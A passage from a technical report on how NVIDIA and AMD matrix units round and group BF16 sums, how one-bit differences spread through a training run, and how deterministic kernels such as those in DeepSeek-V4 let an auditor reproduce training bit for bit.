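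Truncating each term can give a different result from rounding the exact sum towards zero. Suppose the unit keeps 24 fraction bits and adds 1 and −2⁻²⁶. The exact sum is slightly below 1, so rounding it towards zero would give 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the next FP32 number below 1. The unit instead drops the −2⁻²⁶ in step 3 and returns 1.

### Finding the rules from outside

*Hawkeye* presents a system for reproducing NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic on a CPU. Its tests run a single instruction on 16 × 16 tiles, so each output is the sum of 17 terms: the accumulator and 16 products.

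The grouping test shows which terms the unit adds together. The tester picks a subset of the 17 terms, sets them to values of about a million that sum to zero, and sets every other term to about a millionth. The tester then repeats the run with zeros in place of the large values. If the two results are bit-identical, the large values cancelled before the unit added any small terms to them, so the unit sums that subset separately. If the results differ, the unit added some small terms before the large values had cancelled, and those small terms fell below the accumulator's lowest bit.

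*Hawkeye* tested every subset of the terms on Ampere, the A100's generation, and found that the accumulator and the first eight products are the only group of more than one term that the chip sums separately. The chip adds these nine terms in one step, then adds their total to the other eight products in a second step. Hopper, the H100's generation, adds the accumulator and all 16 products in a single sum.

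To measure the internal width, the tester sets two products to 1 and −1 and a third to 2⁻ⁿ. The 1 and −1 cancel, so the result is 2⁻ⁿ if the unit kept that bit and 0 if it did not. The smallest product kept was 2⁻²⁴ on Ampere and 2⁻²⁵ on Hopper, which keeps one more bit.

The rounding test uses the same 1 and −1 but sets the third product to a fraction of the smallest bit that Ampere keeps. The results for four such fractions together rule out every rounding mode except truncation.

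| Third product | In units of 2⁻²⁴ | Result on Ampere | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁵ | 0.5 | 0 | Rounding up |
| −2⁻²⁵ | −0.5 | 0 | Rounding down |
| 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ | 1.5 | 2⁻²⁴ | RNE, which would give 2⁻²³ |
| 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁶ | 0.75 | 0 | Every form of rounding to nearest |

A separate test examines the conversion to FP32 at the end. The tester multiplies 6,144 by itself, which gives 37,748,736, a size at which FP32 numbers are 4 apart. Adding 3 leaves the result unchanged, but subtracting 1 lowers it by a whole step. Rounding to nearest would do the opposite in both cases, so this step truncates too. (The paper prints the drop as 5, which FP32 cannot represent at this size. Truncation gives 4.)

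The last of these tests checks whether the unit normalizes products of 2 or more before adding them. The tester sets two products to 1.5 × 1.5 and 1.5 × (−1.5) and a third to 2⁻²⁴. If the unit normalized 2.25 to 1.125 × 2¹, the larger exponent would shift 2⁻²⁴ out of the accumulator. On Ampere the accumulator keeps 2⁻²⁴, so the unit leaves the product as 2.25 × 2⁰.

As a result, the sum can depend on which factors produced each product, so a simulation has to start from the factors. Khattak and Mikaitis give an example in which the A100 adds 2.25, 2⁻²³, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴. If the 2.25 comes from 1.5 × 1.5, the result is 2.25 + 2⁻²². If it comes from 1 × 2.25, its exponent is one higher, the unit drops both 2⁻²⁴ terms, and the result is 2.25.

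### Different counts for the same accumulator

Sources give the A100's internal width as 24, 25, 26 or 30 bits because they count different parts of the same hardware.

| What the count includes | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction bits only | 24 | 25 |
| Fraction bits and one leading bit | 25 | 26 |
| Fraction bits and two integer bits, since a product can be almost 4 | 26 | 27 |
| The same, with room for carries when the terms add up | 30 | 32 |

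Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the third count and splits the A100's 26 bits into 2 integer bits, 23 fraction bits and 1 extra bit. Khattak and Mikaitis treat the extra bit as a 24th fraction bit. *Hawkeye* describes its 24 bits as including the leading 1, which would leave 23 fraction bits, but in its own test 2⁻²⁴ was not lost when added to 1, which requires 24. A simulator built from that description would have an accumulator one bit too narrow.

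### One dot product on Ampere and Hopper

A BF16 dot product can have the products 1, 2⁻⁸ and four copies of 2⁻²⁵, and an accumulator that starts at 0. The largest exponent is 0, so each chip keeps its full number of fraction bits after the binary point.

On Ampere:

1. The unit keeps 24 fraction bits and drops all four copies of 2⁻²⁵.
2. The FP32 total is 1 + 2⁻⁸.
3. RNE rounds this tie down to 1.

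On Hopper:

1. The unit keeps 25 fraction bits, so the four copies survive and add up to 2⁻²³.
2. The FP32 total is 1 + 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻²³.
3. This is above the rounding boundary, so RNE gives 1.0078125.

The inputs, their order and the final rounding rule are the same, yet the BF16 results are neighbours.

Group size can have the same effect. If the products in positions 1 to 4 are 1, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴, both chips keep all the bits of the sum and return 1.0078125. If the last product moves to position 9, Ampere adds it in the second step. The first step produces 1 + 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻²⁴, which is truncated to 1 + 2⁻⁸ in FP32. The second step also loses its 2⁻²⁴, and the BF16 result is 1. Hopper adds all 16 products at once and still returns 1.0078125.

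Xie and colleagues report that Hopper also has a shorter BF16 instruction, which adds only eight products at a time. A kernel that uses it still adds them with Hopper's 25 fraction bits. An auditor therefore has to know which instruction the kernel used as well as which chip it ran on.

Khattak and Mikaitis found that the L40S, from the Ada Lovelace generation, treats BF16 exactly as the older A100 does, and that the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, matches the H100. An auditor with a B200 can therefore reproduce the results of an H100's individual instructions, provided the software issues the same ones in the same order.

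An example at the start of *Hawkeye* is probably mislabelled, because the result it gives for an A100 is what an H100 would produce. The example multiplies the FP16 vectors (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) and gives the result as 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, although the paper later finds that the two generations have the same structure. Next to 65504, a unit with 24 fraction bits keeps nothing smaller than 2⁻⁹, about 0.00195, so both chips should drop the two small products and return 0. With the H100's extra bit, each small product becomes 2⁻¹⁰ and the two add up to 2⁻⁹, which prints as 0.0020.

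### Very large and very small products

Because BF16 shares FP32's range, the product of two BF16 numbers can be too large or too small for FP32. FP16 products never are.

Ampere allows a product to exceed the FP32 range until its group's total is converted to FP32. *Hawkeye* tested this with the products 2¹²⁸, −2¹²⁸ and 2¹²⁷. The first is too large for FP32, but the unit returned the correct sum, 2¹²⁷. When *Hawkeye* put 2¹²⁸ in position 1 and a large negative product in position 9, the result was infinity, because the first group's total overflowed on conversion before the second group was added. Under Hopper's rules, 2¹²⁸ in position 1 and −2¹²⁸ in position 9 share a group and cancel to 0.

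When the accumulator is 0 and every product is tiny, Ampere aligns the terms to an exponent no lower than −132, and Hopper to one no lower than −133. With 24 fraction bits, the smallest product that can affect an Ampere result is 2⁻¹⁵⁶. *Hawkeye* confirmed this limit with two subtractions. Subtracting 2⁻¹⁵⁶ from 2⁻¹⁴⁸ gave 2⁻¹⁴⁹, because FP32 numbers in this range are 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart and truncation goes down to the next one. Subtracting 2⁻¹⁵⁷ instead gave 2⁻¹⁴⁸, because the unit dropped the smaller product.

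Khattak and Mikaitis found that the limit rises to −126 if the accumulator holds a subnormal number (a nonzero number smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ in magnitude). A simulator that treats a zero accumulator like any other small number will get some cases wrong.

### AMD's rules

Xie and colleagues extended the testing to AMD. They report covering ten GPU architectures, but their list of test machines includes only nine, seven from NVIDIA and two from AMD. To describe all the instructions, they needed nine algorithms, five of which apply to BF16. They tested each instruction on more than a million sets of random inputs, and the algorithms' outputs matched the hardware's bit for bit, except for the encoding of some invalid results.

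The two AMD generations tested work differently from NVIDIA's chips and from each other. CDNA2, the generation of the MI210 and MI250, processes products in groups of four, or two with some older BF16 instructions. It adds neighbouring products in pairs, adds the pair sums together, and adds the group's total to the accumulator. Each step is an ordinary FP32 addition with RNE. CDNA2 also replaces subnormal numbers with zero.

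The MI210 that Fuadi and colleagues tested kept two products of 2⁻²⁴ only when they were adjacent, because it adds adjacent products together, giving 2⁻²³, before adding the result to the accumulator. It adds distant products to the accumulator one at a time, and each is lost.

CDNA3, the generation of the MI300, is closer to Ampere. It aligns eight products, truncates them to 24 fraction bits and adds them exactly, without the accumulator. It then aligns the accumulator with this sum, rounding towards minus infinity when bits do not fit. Finally, it converts the result to FP32 with RNE.

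Rounding down introduces a bias. Xie and colleagues had an MI300X add the products 2048 × 2048 and −2048 × 2048 to an accumulator of −0.000001. The products cancel, but at their magnitude the smallest bit the matrix unit keeps is worth 0.25. The unit therefore rounds the accumulator down to −0.25 and returns that, whereas truncation or RNE would give 0. The example uses FP16, but the BF16 instructions follow the same algorithm.

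Two papers disagree on how many fraction bits CDNA3 keeps when it shifts the sum of the products to match a larger accumulator. The *MMA-Sim* paper gives 31. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* found that the unit keeps 32, then rounds down once more after adding the accumulator, which can look like 31 to someone who sees only the inputs and outputs. The code released with *MMA-Sim* already uses 32, so an auditor should follow the code rather than the paper.

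The older CDNA1 generation is the simplest and the most accurate within each step. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* found that CDNA1 adds the accumulator and two BF16 products exactly, then rounds once to FP32 with RNE. It also correctly returns 0 for 2¹²⁹ − 2¹²⁹. On CDNA2 and CDNA3, products of that size overflow to infinity before they can cancel, and the result is NaN.

| Generation | BF16 products per step | Treatment of low bits | Conversion to FP32 |
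|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Ampere, Ada Lovelace | 8, with the accumulator | Truncated after 24 fraction bits | Truncation |
| NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell | 16, with the accumulator | Truncated after 25 fraction bits | Truncation |
| AMD CDNA1 | 2, with the accumulator | All kept | RNE |
| AMD CDNA2 | 4 or 2, in pairs, then the accumulator | Rounded at every addition | RNE |
| AMD CDNA3 | 8, then the accumulator | Truncated after 24 fraction bits, then rounded down | RNE |

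Applying these rules to five short sums gives a different pattern of BF16 results for each of four generations. In every sum, the accumulator starts at 0, the unlisted positions hold 0, and CDNA2 uses groups of four. Each exact total is slightly above the rounding boundary, so exact addition followed by rounding to BF16 would always give 1.0078125.

| Products and positions | Ampere | Hopper | CDNA2 | CDNA3 |
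|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2⁻⁸, then four of 2⁻²⁵, in 1–6 | 1 | 1.0078125 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁴ in 1–4 | 1.0078125 | 1.0078125 | 1.0078125 | 1.0078125 |
| 1, 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻²⁴ in 1–4 | 1.0078125 | 1.0078125 | 1 | 1.0078125 |
| 1, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻²⁴ in 1–3 and 2⁻²⁴ in 9 | 1 | 1.0078125 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2⁻⁸ in 1–2 and 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁵ in 9–10 | 1 | 1 | 1.0078125 | 1.0078125 |

In the third sum, swapping two products within a group changes the result only on CDNA2. In the last sum, the small terms add up to three quarters of an FP32 step, which NVIDIA's chips truncate and AMD's round up.

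### How much a random test can establish

*Hawkeye* reports that its simulators matched the hardware on all 100,000 random 16 × 16 tile products tested and also reproduced products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Simulating one such BF16 product on an Apple M4 Pro processor took 52.5 seconds under Ampere's rules and 48.2 seconds under Hopper's. These results are strong, but earlier models that looked plausible turned out to be wrong.

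A model built only from targeted tests can miss rules that nobody thought to test for. Khattak and Mikaitis simulated such a model, which normalized every product, and compared it with real chips on 100,000 random BF16 inputs. Its results differed from the A100's in 9.6% of cases and from the H100's in 9.2%. After they corrected this error, a user's report on GitHub led them to the special rules for very small products.

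Random tests can also miss errors. A simulator of CDNA3 in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* passed a million random FP16 tests, then failed one of the next 1.25 million. Inputs with every bit chosen at random never exposed a fault in the CDNA3 simulators, but inputs with exponents spread evenly over the range did.

The paper also calculates how much a clean record is worth. If N independent tests produce no mismatch, and every mismatch rate was equally plausible beforehand, then with probability 1 − ε the true rate is below about

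ln(1/ε) / (N + 1)

For ten million tests and ε of one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. In the earlier example of a layer with 33.5 million outputs, that rate would allow about 46 errors even if each output needed only one instruction. The true rate may well be zero, but tests of this size cannot prove it. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, so an auditor would do well to test a simulator on numbers from the training run itself.

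A match between two programs on the same GPU is weaker evidence about the unit's internal rules. Yang and colleagues assume that one instruction adds its products and the accumulator exactly and rounds once, and they report that all their measurements agree with this. But they compared NVIDIA's library with their own kernels on the same chips, so both sides truncated in the same way and the comparison could not reveal the truncation. A simulator built on their assumption would give wrong results. If the single rounding were RNE, it would give 1.0078125 for the last sum in the table, where the unit's rules on Hopper give 1. If it were rounding towards zero, the simulator would give a value below 1 for 1 − 2⁻²⁶, where the unit returns 1. Their account of the order in which the library chains its instructions does not depend on this assumption, so an auditor can combine that order with the truncation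 rules found by the other studies.

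## What one changed bit does to a training run

Even with a very accurate simulator, or two chips whose results rarely differ, one BF16 activation can differ by a single ulp. Rounding may remove the difference at the next operation. If it doesn't, the difference reaches most of the gradient within the same training step. BF16 rounding may still mask it when the optimizer updates the weights.

### Through the next matrix multiplication

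A layer multiplies a matrix of activations, with one row per token, by a matrix of weights. Output j for token t is

y[t, j] = Σₖ x[t, k] · w[k, j]

If one activation x[t, k] changes by δ, every output in row t changes by δ · w[k, j] before rounding. The other rows stay the same.

Suppose the activations and outputs all lie between 1 and 2, the weights are 0.02 or −0.02, and the layer has 2,048 outputs per token. Changing one activation by one ulp moves each of its token's outputs by 0.02 ulp. By the d/65,536 rule, about 2% of those outputs, or 41, round differently.

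In the next layer of the same kind, 41 inputs have changed. Their effects partly cancel because the weights have different signs, but each output moves by about 0.1 ulp on average, and about 210 outputs round differently. After a third layer, about 470 do. Real networks have normalization and nonlinear functions between the multiplications, so these counts are only a rough guide.

A flip in a small activation changes fewer outputs. Near 0.01, adjacent BF16 values are 2⁻¹⁴ apart, 128 times closer than just above 1. The expected number of changed outputs falls from 41 to 0.3, and there is a 73% chance that none of the 2,048 outputs changes.

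Multiplying by weights keeps the difference in one token's row. Attention in a language model spreads it to later tokens, because it computes their outputs using the keys and values of earlier ones.

### Into the shared gradient

The backward pass uses the same activations again. If g[t, j] is the gradient of the loss with respect to output j for token t, the layer computes

∂L/∂w[k, j] = Σₜ x[t, k] · g[t, j]

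∂L/∂x[t, k] = Σⱼ g[t, j] · w[k, j]

Because the activation x[t, k] appears in the first formula, a flipped bit in it changes the gradients in row k of the weight matrix, even if rounding removed its effect on every output in the forward pass. If the flip did reach the loss, the values g[t, j] also change, and these are used to compute the gradients in every row. The second formula passes the change back to the preceding layer, so a flip near the end of the network also alters the gradients near the start.

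Adding up the tokens dilutes the change. Suppose the batch has 4 million tokens whose contributions to a gradient are similar in size and random in sign, and one token's contribution changes by 0.5%, roughly one BF16 ulp. The total is about 2,000 times as large as one contribution, so its relative change is

0.005 / 2,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶

This is at least 20 FP32 ulps, so nearly every gradient summed in FP32 changes. Rounding each total to BF16 would remove the change in more than 99.9% of the elements.

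The devices then add their gradients and all use the same total, so a flip on one device affects the update on every device. Gradient clipping can also spread the change to the update of every weight in the model. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, describe the usual rule, in which the trainer multiplies every gradient by τ/‖G‖ if the norm of the whole gradient, ‖G‖, exceeds a threshold τ. One changed gradient can change this factor.

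### Rounding at the weight update

With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the optimizer's average m takes in a tenth of each new gradient. If successive gradients are mostly independent noise, m is about 0.23 times as large as one gradient. The relative change in m is then

0.1 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.23 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

The update is therefore off by about one part in a million.

For a weight near 0.02, the BF16 gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. An update of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ moves the weight by 3.7 gaps, and an error of one part in a million in that update is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. As before, the chance of a mismatch is the error divided by the gap. For 1.6 billion weights, about the size of Donaghy and colleagues' model, the expected number that round differently is

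1.6 × 10⁹ × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 2⁻¹³ ≈ 5,900

More than 99.999% of the BF16 weights match, but a smaller share of the FP32 results do. Near 0.02, adjacent FP32 values are 2⁻²⁹ apart, about four times the error, so around 390 million of the FP32 results differ by one ulp.

This illustration assumes that every weight is near 0.02, every update has the same relative error, and the results are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries. The last assumption matters most. If the weights existed only in BF16 and every update were exactly 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, every result would lie 3.69 gaps from the old weight, so none would be near a boundary and all 1.6 billion would match.

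Fine-tuning with small learning rates comes close to this situation. Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate η. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) notes that, without a master copy, weights above a threshold between 256η and 512η therefore never move. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁶, the upper end of that range is about 0.0015. For weights larger than this, both parties round back to the old value even if their updates differ by several percent.

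With an FP32 master copy, updates can accumulate without changing the BF16 weights. *Draw Once* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, points out that when training starts from a BF16 checkpoint, every master weight begins exactly on a BF16 number, half the gap between adjacent BF16 numbers from the nearest rounding boundary. A weight of 0.02 needs at least 21 steps of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the same direction to cross that boundary. The paper cites two measurements in which about 99% of weights, once converted to BF16, were unchanged after a step. An auditor who checked only the BF16 weights in the first steps of such a run would probably find a match even if the gradients differed noticeably.

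FP16 rounds away fewer small changes than BF16 because the gaps between its values are eight times smaller. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that after four optimizer steps, 1.16% of the weights had changed in BF16, compared with 9.21% in FP16.

### What the FP32 values carry forward

Even where the BF16 weights match, m, v and any master copy still differ between the runs, and how long a difference lasts depends on which of them it is in. Altenbernd and colleagues trained with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, a weight decay of 0.01 and, for their smallest model, a peak learning rate of 0.001. Suppose two runs with these settings receive different gradients in one step and identical gradients afterwards. Ignoring rounding, the differences shrink as follows.

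| Stored value | Factor per step | Time to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0.9 | To 1% in 44 steps |
| v | 0.999 | To 1% in about 4,600 steps |
| Master weight | 0.99999 at the peak learning rate | To half in about 69,000 steps |

While m and v differ, they also produce different updates, which add to the difference in the master weights.

If the two parties' master copies of a weight differ by one FP32 ulp and the weight moves by several BF16 gaps per step, the BF16 copies differ at one step in 65,536 on average. If hundreds of millions of master weights differ, as in the illustration, thousands of BF16 copies differ at every step.

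A changed BF16 weight has a larger effect than a changed activation because the weight w[k, j] helps compute output j for every token in the batch. For a weight near 0.02, one ulp is about 0.6% of its value. In the next step, the two parties therefore start from different BF16 numbers throughout the batch, and the table's assumption of identical gradients no longer holds.

### Experiments with tiny perturbations

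Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier deterministically on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then repeated the run after changing one randomly chosen first-layer weight by one ulp, the smallest change possible in FP32. The two runs' accuracies were 25.56% and 25.74% after one epoch, or pass through the data, and 30.85% and 41.27% after three. They were close again when training ended after 500 epochs, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

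Repeating this 100 times with different weights produced about as much variation as any other source of randomness.

| What varied between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | Test images on which two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, by one FP32 ulp | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| Order of operations in NVIDIA's cuDNN library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All the initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
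| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The instability comes from training networks with more than one layer. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in linear models, no test prediction changed. When they added one hidden layer, accuracy varied by 0.14 to 0.28 percentage points.

The result does not transfer directly to BF16 training. If the trainer keeps FP32 master weights, changing one of them by one FP32 ulp has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of changing the BF16 copy used in the first step. If the copy stays the same, the two runs compute identical gradients until their versions of that weight round to different BF16 values. A flipped bit in a BF16 activation takes effect immediately, because the next operation uses the changed value.

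Later work measured whether the models end up in different places as well as whether their predictions differ. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network with the same data order and deterministic arithmetic, after perturbing one of them once. At the end they evaluated the loss ℓ along the straight line between the two sets of weights, θ and θ′. The loss barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

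ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

A barrier near zero suggests that both copies reached the same low-loss region. A large one means that they settled in different regions.

Kwok and colleagues found that perturbing a single weight at the start of training caused a large barrier in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a perturbation of about 10% of the weights' initial scale still caused a barrier. A wider, shallower network with a longer learning-rate warm-up was more stable, but no setting removed the early instability. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) similarly reports that a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ could cause a substantial barrier if it came early enough.

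These findings seem to conflict with an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who trained identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then switched on a source of randomness. Final accuracy varied nearly as much as when the randomness was on from the start. The results probably differ because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the run once, whereas the randomness in the earlier experiment continued to the end. Accuracy can also vary between models that have no barrier between them. An auditor whose chip rounds differently at every step also disturbs the run continually, so starting from a late checkpoint does not make the bits match.

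Pretrained models are usually more stable, with exceptions. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model BERT on two tasks, the checkpoint pretrained longest, for 2 million steps, had the largest barriers. In fine-tuned language models, the distance between the weights had little or no correlation with the barrier.

Evidence from larger models comes mainly from faulty hardware. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy ones. All 15 healthy machines produced identical bits, so every difference came from a fault. One faulty machine matched its healthy partner until step 450 of pretraining, then its weights quickly diverged. On most of the faulty machines, the weights drifted at similar rates even though the faults differed greatly in frequency and size.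 Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly pushes the run onto another path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate. Many of the faults were far larger than one BF16 ulp, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the effect of rounding differences.

### Different weights, similar quality

The runs that drifted apart in the pretraining experiment had almost identical losses. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks. On one task, a science quiz, models trained on faulty machines answered up to 17.2% of questions differently from the model trained on a healthy machine. Changing only the data order on a healthy machine changed 18.7% of the answers.

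Rounding differences seem to affect the loss even less. Xia, Xu and colleagues (*TrainSDC*, 2026) repeated fault-free training of two language models, with 124 and 135 million parameters, to measure the effect of ordinary nondeterminism. Final losses differed by less than 0.0005, although the gap reached 0.009 at individual steps. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (*Randomness in Neural Network Training*, 2021) tested many networks and types of hardware and found that nondeterminism had no noticeable effect on top-1 accuracy, the share of examples where the model's first choice is right.

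Even the remaining variation in accuracy is mostly an effect of the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different random seeds and split the test images in half. The best quarter of the models on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on new images was about a twentieth of the variance on the test set, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points on new images. Fine-tuning the large version of BERT was an exception, because those runs did differ in quality. Jordan also reproduced the effect of changing one weight, but found that it depended on how long the model was trained.

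Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix instructions while pretraining a 60-million-parameter model in BF16. They did this in about one step in ten, for 1,000 steps. Flips in the fraction or sign bits did not noticeably change the final loss, while flips in the higher exponent bits raised it or produced invalid numbers. In a second experiment, limited to the sign bit and the seven highest exponent bits, every run ended with different weights from the fault-free run, even when its loss was normal.

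The immediate change in loss doesn't reliably predict the lasting effect. When Xia and colleagues corrupted the queries and keys, the values that determine which tokens attend to each other, the loss barely changed at first but ended up furthest from normal. Errors in other parts of the forward pass caused larger jumps that faded. Each fault flipped four random bits in 100,000 numbers, so its effect was much larger than that of one rounding difference.

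An auditor therefore learns little from a normal loss about whether the bits match. Shanmugavelu and colleagues separately measure the share of array elements that differ and the elements' average relative difference. Two training runs can have a small average difference even when nearly every element differs, but a bit-exact audit requires that no elements differ.

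## Repeating a run on the same kind of machine

A single flipped bit can change most of the gradient within one step, so an auditor who wants matching bits has to prevent the first difference. The easiest way is run-to-run determinism, using the same GPU model, software and layout as the trainer.

People who train models also want runs to repeat exactly. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) debugs production training by comparing runs bit by bit, because losses and gradient norms are too noisy to show where a fault began. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes deterministic training as an increasingly standard practice in industry.

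Healthy hardware can repeat a run bit for bit, as Ma and colleagues showed with 15 identical machines, but ordinary software often doesn't. Zhu and colleagues ran the same text twice through one unmodified program with the same configuration. The token probabilities differed between the two runs by 95% to 97% as much as they differed between a training program and a separate inference program.

### Atomic additions

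Atomic additions let many threads add to the same memory address without losing any contribution, but the order varies with the threads' timing.

This matters most in the backward pass of attention. The widely used FlashAttention kernels split the keys and values into tiles and assign each tile to one of the GPU's multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor can compute the gradients for its keys and values without the others, because it processes all the queries that use them. But the gradient for a query needs a contribution from every key tile the query attends to, so many multiprocessors add into the same buffer.

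FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode in which the multiprocessors take turns in a fixed order. On NVIDIA's H800, Qiang and colleagues found that the mode lowered the throughput of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9%, mostly because multiprocessors were idle.

Idle time is a particular problem in language models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. With four multiprocessors and four tiles of queries, the first multiprocessor holds the earliest keys, which all four query tiles use, while the last holds keys that only the last query tile uses. If every multiprocessor goes through the queries from first to last, the first one reaches the last query tile at the end, and the last one, which has already computed its only contribution, must wait for its turn to add it. Each attention head therefore takes about four units of time, although the average multiprocessor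 has only 2.5 units of work.

Qiang and colleagues reverse the order of the queries. Every multiprocessor starts with the last query tile, and the ones with little work finish early and move on to the next head. In their model, n multiprocessors need about (n + 1)/2 units of time per head instead of n, which is nearly twice as fast when n is large. In practice, their schedules made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. If the largest slowdown from deterministic mode and the largest gain from their schedules applied to the same case, the result would still be about 20% slower than the version that allows atomic additions in any order.

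The two deterministic versions can produce different bits because reversing the query order also reverses the order in which a multiprocessor sums the gradients for its keys and values. An auditor therefore has to use the same schedule as the trainer, and an entry of "deterministic attention" in a training log does not identify which schedule was used.

Other kernels avoid the waiting by using more memory. In *TurboPairFormer* (2026), a system for training protein-folding models, each group of threads writes its partial sum to a separate place in memory, and a second kernel adds the partial sums in index order. FlashAttention-3's turns follow the same order, so the two methods would give bit-identical results if their partial sums were identical. *LLMQ* (2025), a program for pretraining on consumer GPUs, also replaces atomic additions with buffers and a second kernel, but its guarantee of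 identical bits covers only runs on the same hardware with the same software. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, uses either ordered atomics or buffers, depending on the operation.

### Kernel choice and sums across devices

According to Qiang and colleagues, most other operations can be made reproducible with little overhead. Normalization and the forward pass of attention usually complete each sum within one group of threads. Matrix products vary from run to run only if the kernel splits individual dot products among groups, and large training batches provide enough parallel work without such splitting.

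The kernel must also stay the same, but an autotuner may choose a different one in each run. Yang and colleagues worked out which tuning parameters affect the bits of the result. Loading data further ahead of the arithmetic does not, because the additions keep their order. Changing the number of threads, or how many numbers each thread holds, can regroup the sum and so change how it rounds.

Yang and colleagues also built a checker that tests whether two compiled kernels always return the same bits. It never reports two kernels as equal when they are not, though it may report a difference between kernels that always return the same bits. An autotuner can use it to look for the fastest kernel among those that match, so training can be deterministic and still be tuned. They also warn that the GPU driver sometimes finishes compiling a kernel when the program loads, so a driver update can change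 the bits even though the program has not changed.

Between GPUs, the communication library decides how to add the gradients. In a common method, the GPUs form a ring and cut the gradient into as many pieces as there are GPUs. Each piece starts at a different GPU and collects one contribution at every stop. If four GPUs hold the values g₀ to g₃ for some weight, the sum depends on the piece that contains the weight:

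Piece A: ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₀

Piece B: ((g₂ + g₃) + g₀) + g₁

A library that adds along a tree might instead compute (g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃). Forcing the library to use a ring prevents this, but a weight can still move from piece A to piece B if the auditor packs the gradients into buffers of a different size. "The same layout" therefore has to include the number of GPUs, their order in the ring, and the buffer sizes.

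### DeepSeek-V4's kernels

The most detailed account of deterministic kernels in a very large run is in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on two mixture-of-experts models. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek wanted to trace the causes of sudden jumps in the loss, and to get the same bits from its pretraining, later training and inference programs.

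| Operation | What could vary | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, backward pass | The order of atomic additions | Gave each multiprocessor its own buffer, then summed the buffers in a fixed order |
| Experts, backward pass | Where data from different GPUs lands in a shared buffer | Fixed the token order on each GPU and separated the buffers by sending GPU |
| Matrix products | The kernel chosen by NVIDIA's library, cuBLAS | Replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own library, DeepGEMM |
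| A matrix product with only 24 outputs per token | The order of partial sums in split dot products | Stored each part separately and added the parts in a second kernel |
| Compiled arithmetic | Approximations and rearrangements by the compiler | Switched off "fast math" and made approximations something programmers must request |

DeepSeek split the dot products in the product with 24 outputs because, with so few outputs, a small batch would otherwise leave most of the GPU idle. It kept the result deterministic by fixing the order of the parts. It avoids splitting elsewhere mainly because the split usually depends on the batch size, and DeepSeek wanted each token's result to be the same in every batch.

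DeepSeek wrote most of its smaller kernels in TileLang, a language whose compiler simplifies formulas the same way as NVIDIA's standard compiler. Programmers can also fix how a TileLang kernel arranges its data, which fixes the order of addition. These two features let DeepSeek check a TileLang kernel bit for bit against a hand-written one.

In DeepSeek's method, each GPU sends its expert gradients to the GPU responsible for that part of the model, which adds them all locally in FP32 instead of passing partial sums around a ring. DeepSeek gives accuracy as the reason, but the method also makes it easy to fix the order of addition, because one GPU holds all the terms before it adds any. However, DeepSeek rounds these gradients stochastically to BF16 before sending them, so an auditor would need the same random bits as well as the same order.

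DeepSeek gives no figure for the slowdown, describing it only as "minimal performance overhead". It reports that DeepGEMM matches or beats ordinary split matrix products in most major cases, and that the kernels remain competitive under the strict compiler settings. These comparisons cover individual kernels, so they do not show how much longer the whole training run took. Achieving these results also requires a team that can write its own matrix library.

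### Deterministic modes in Megatron Core and PyTorch

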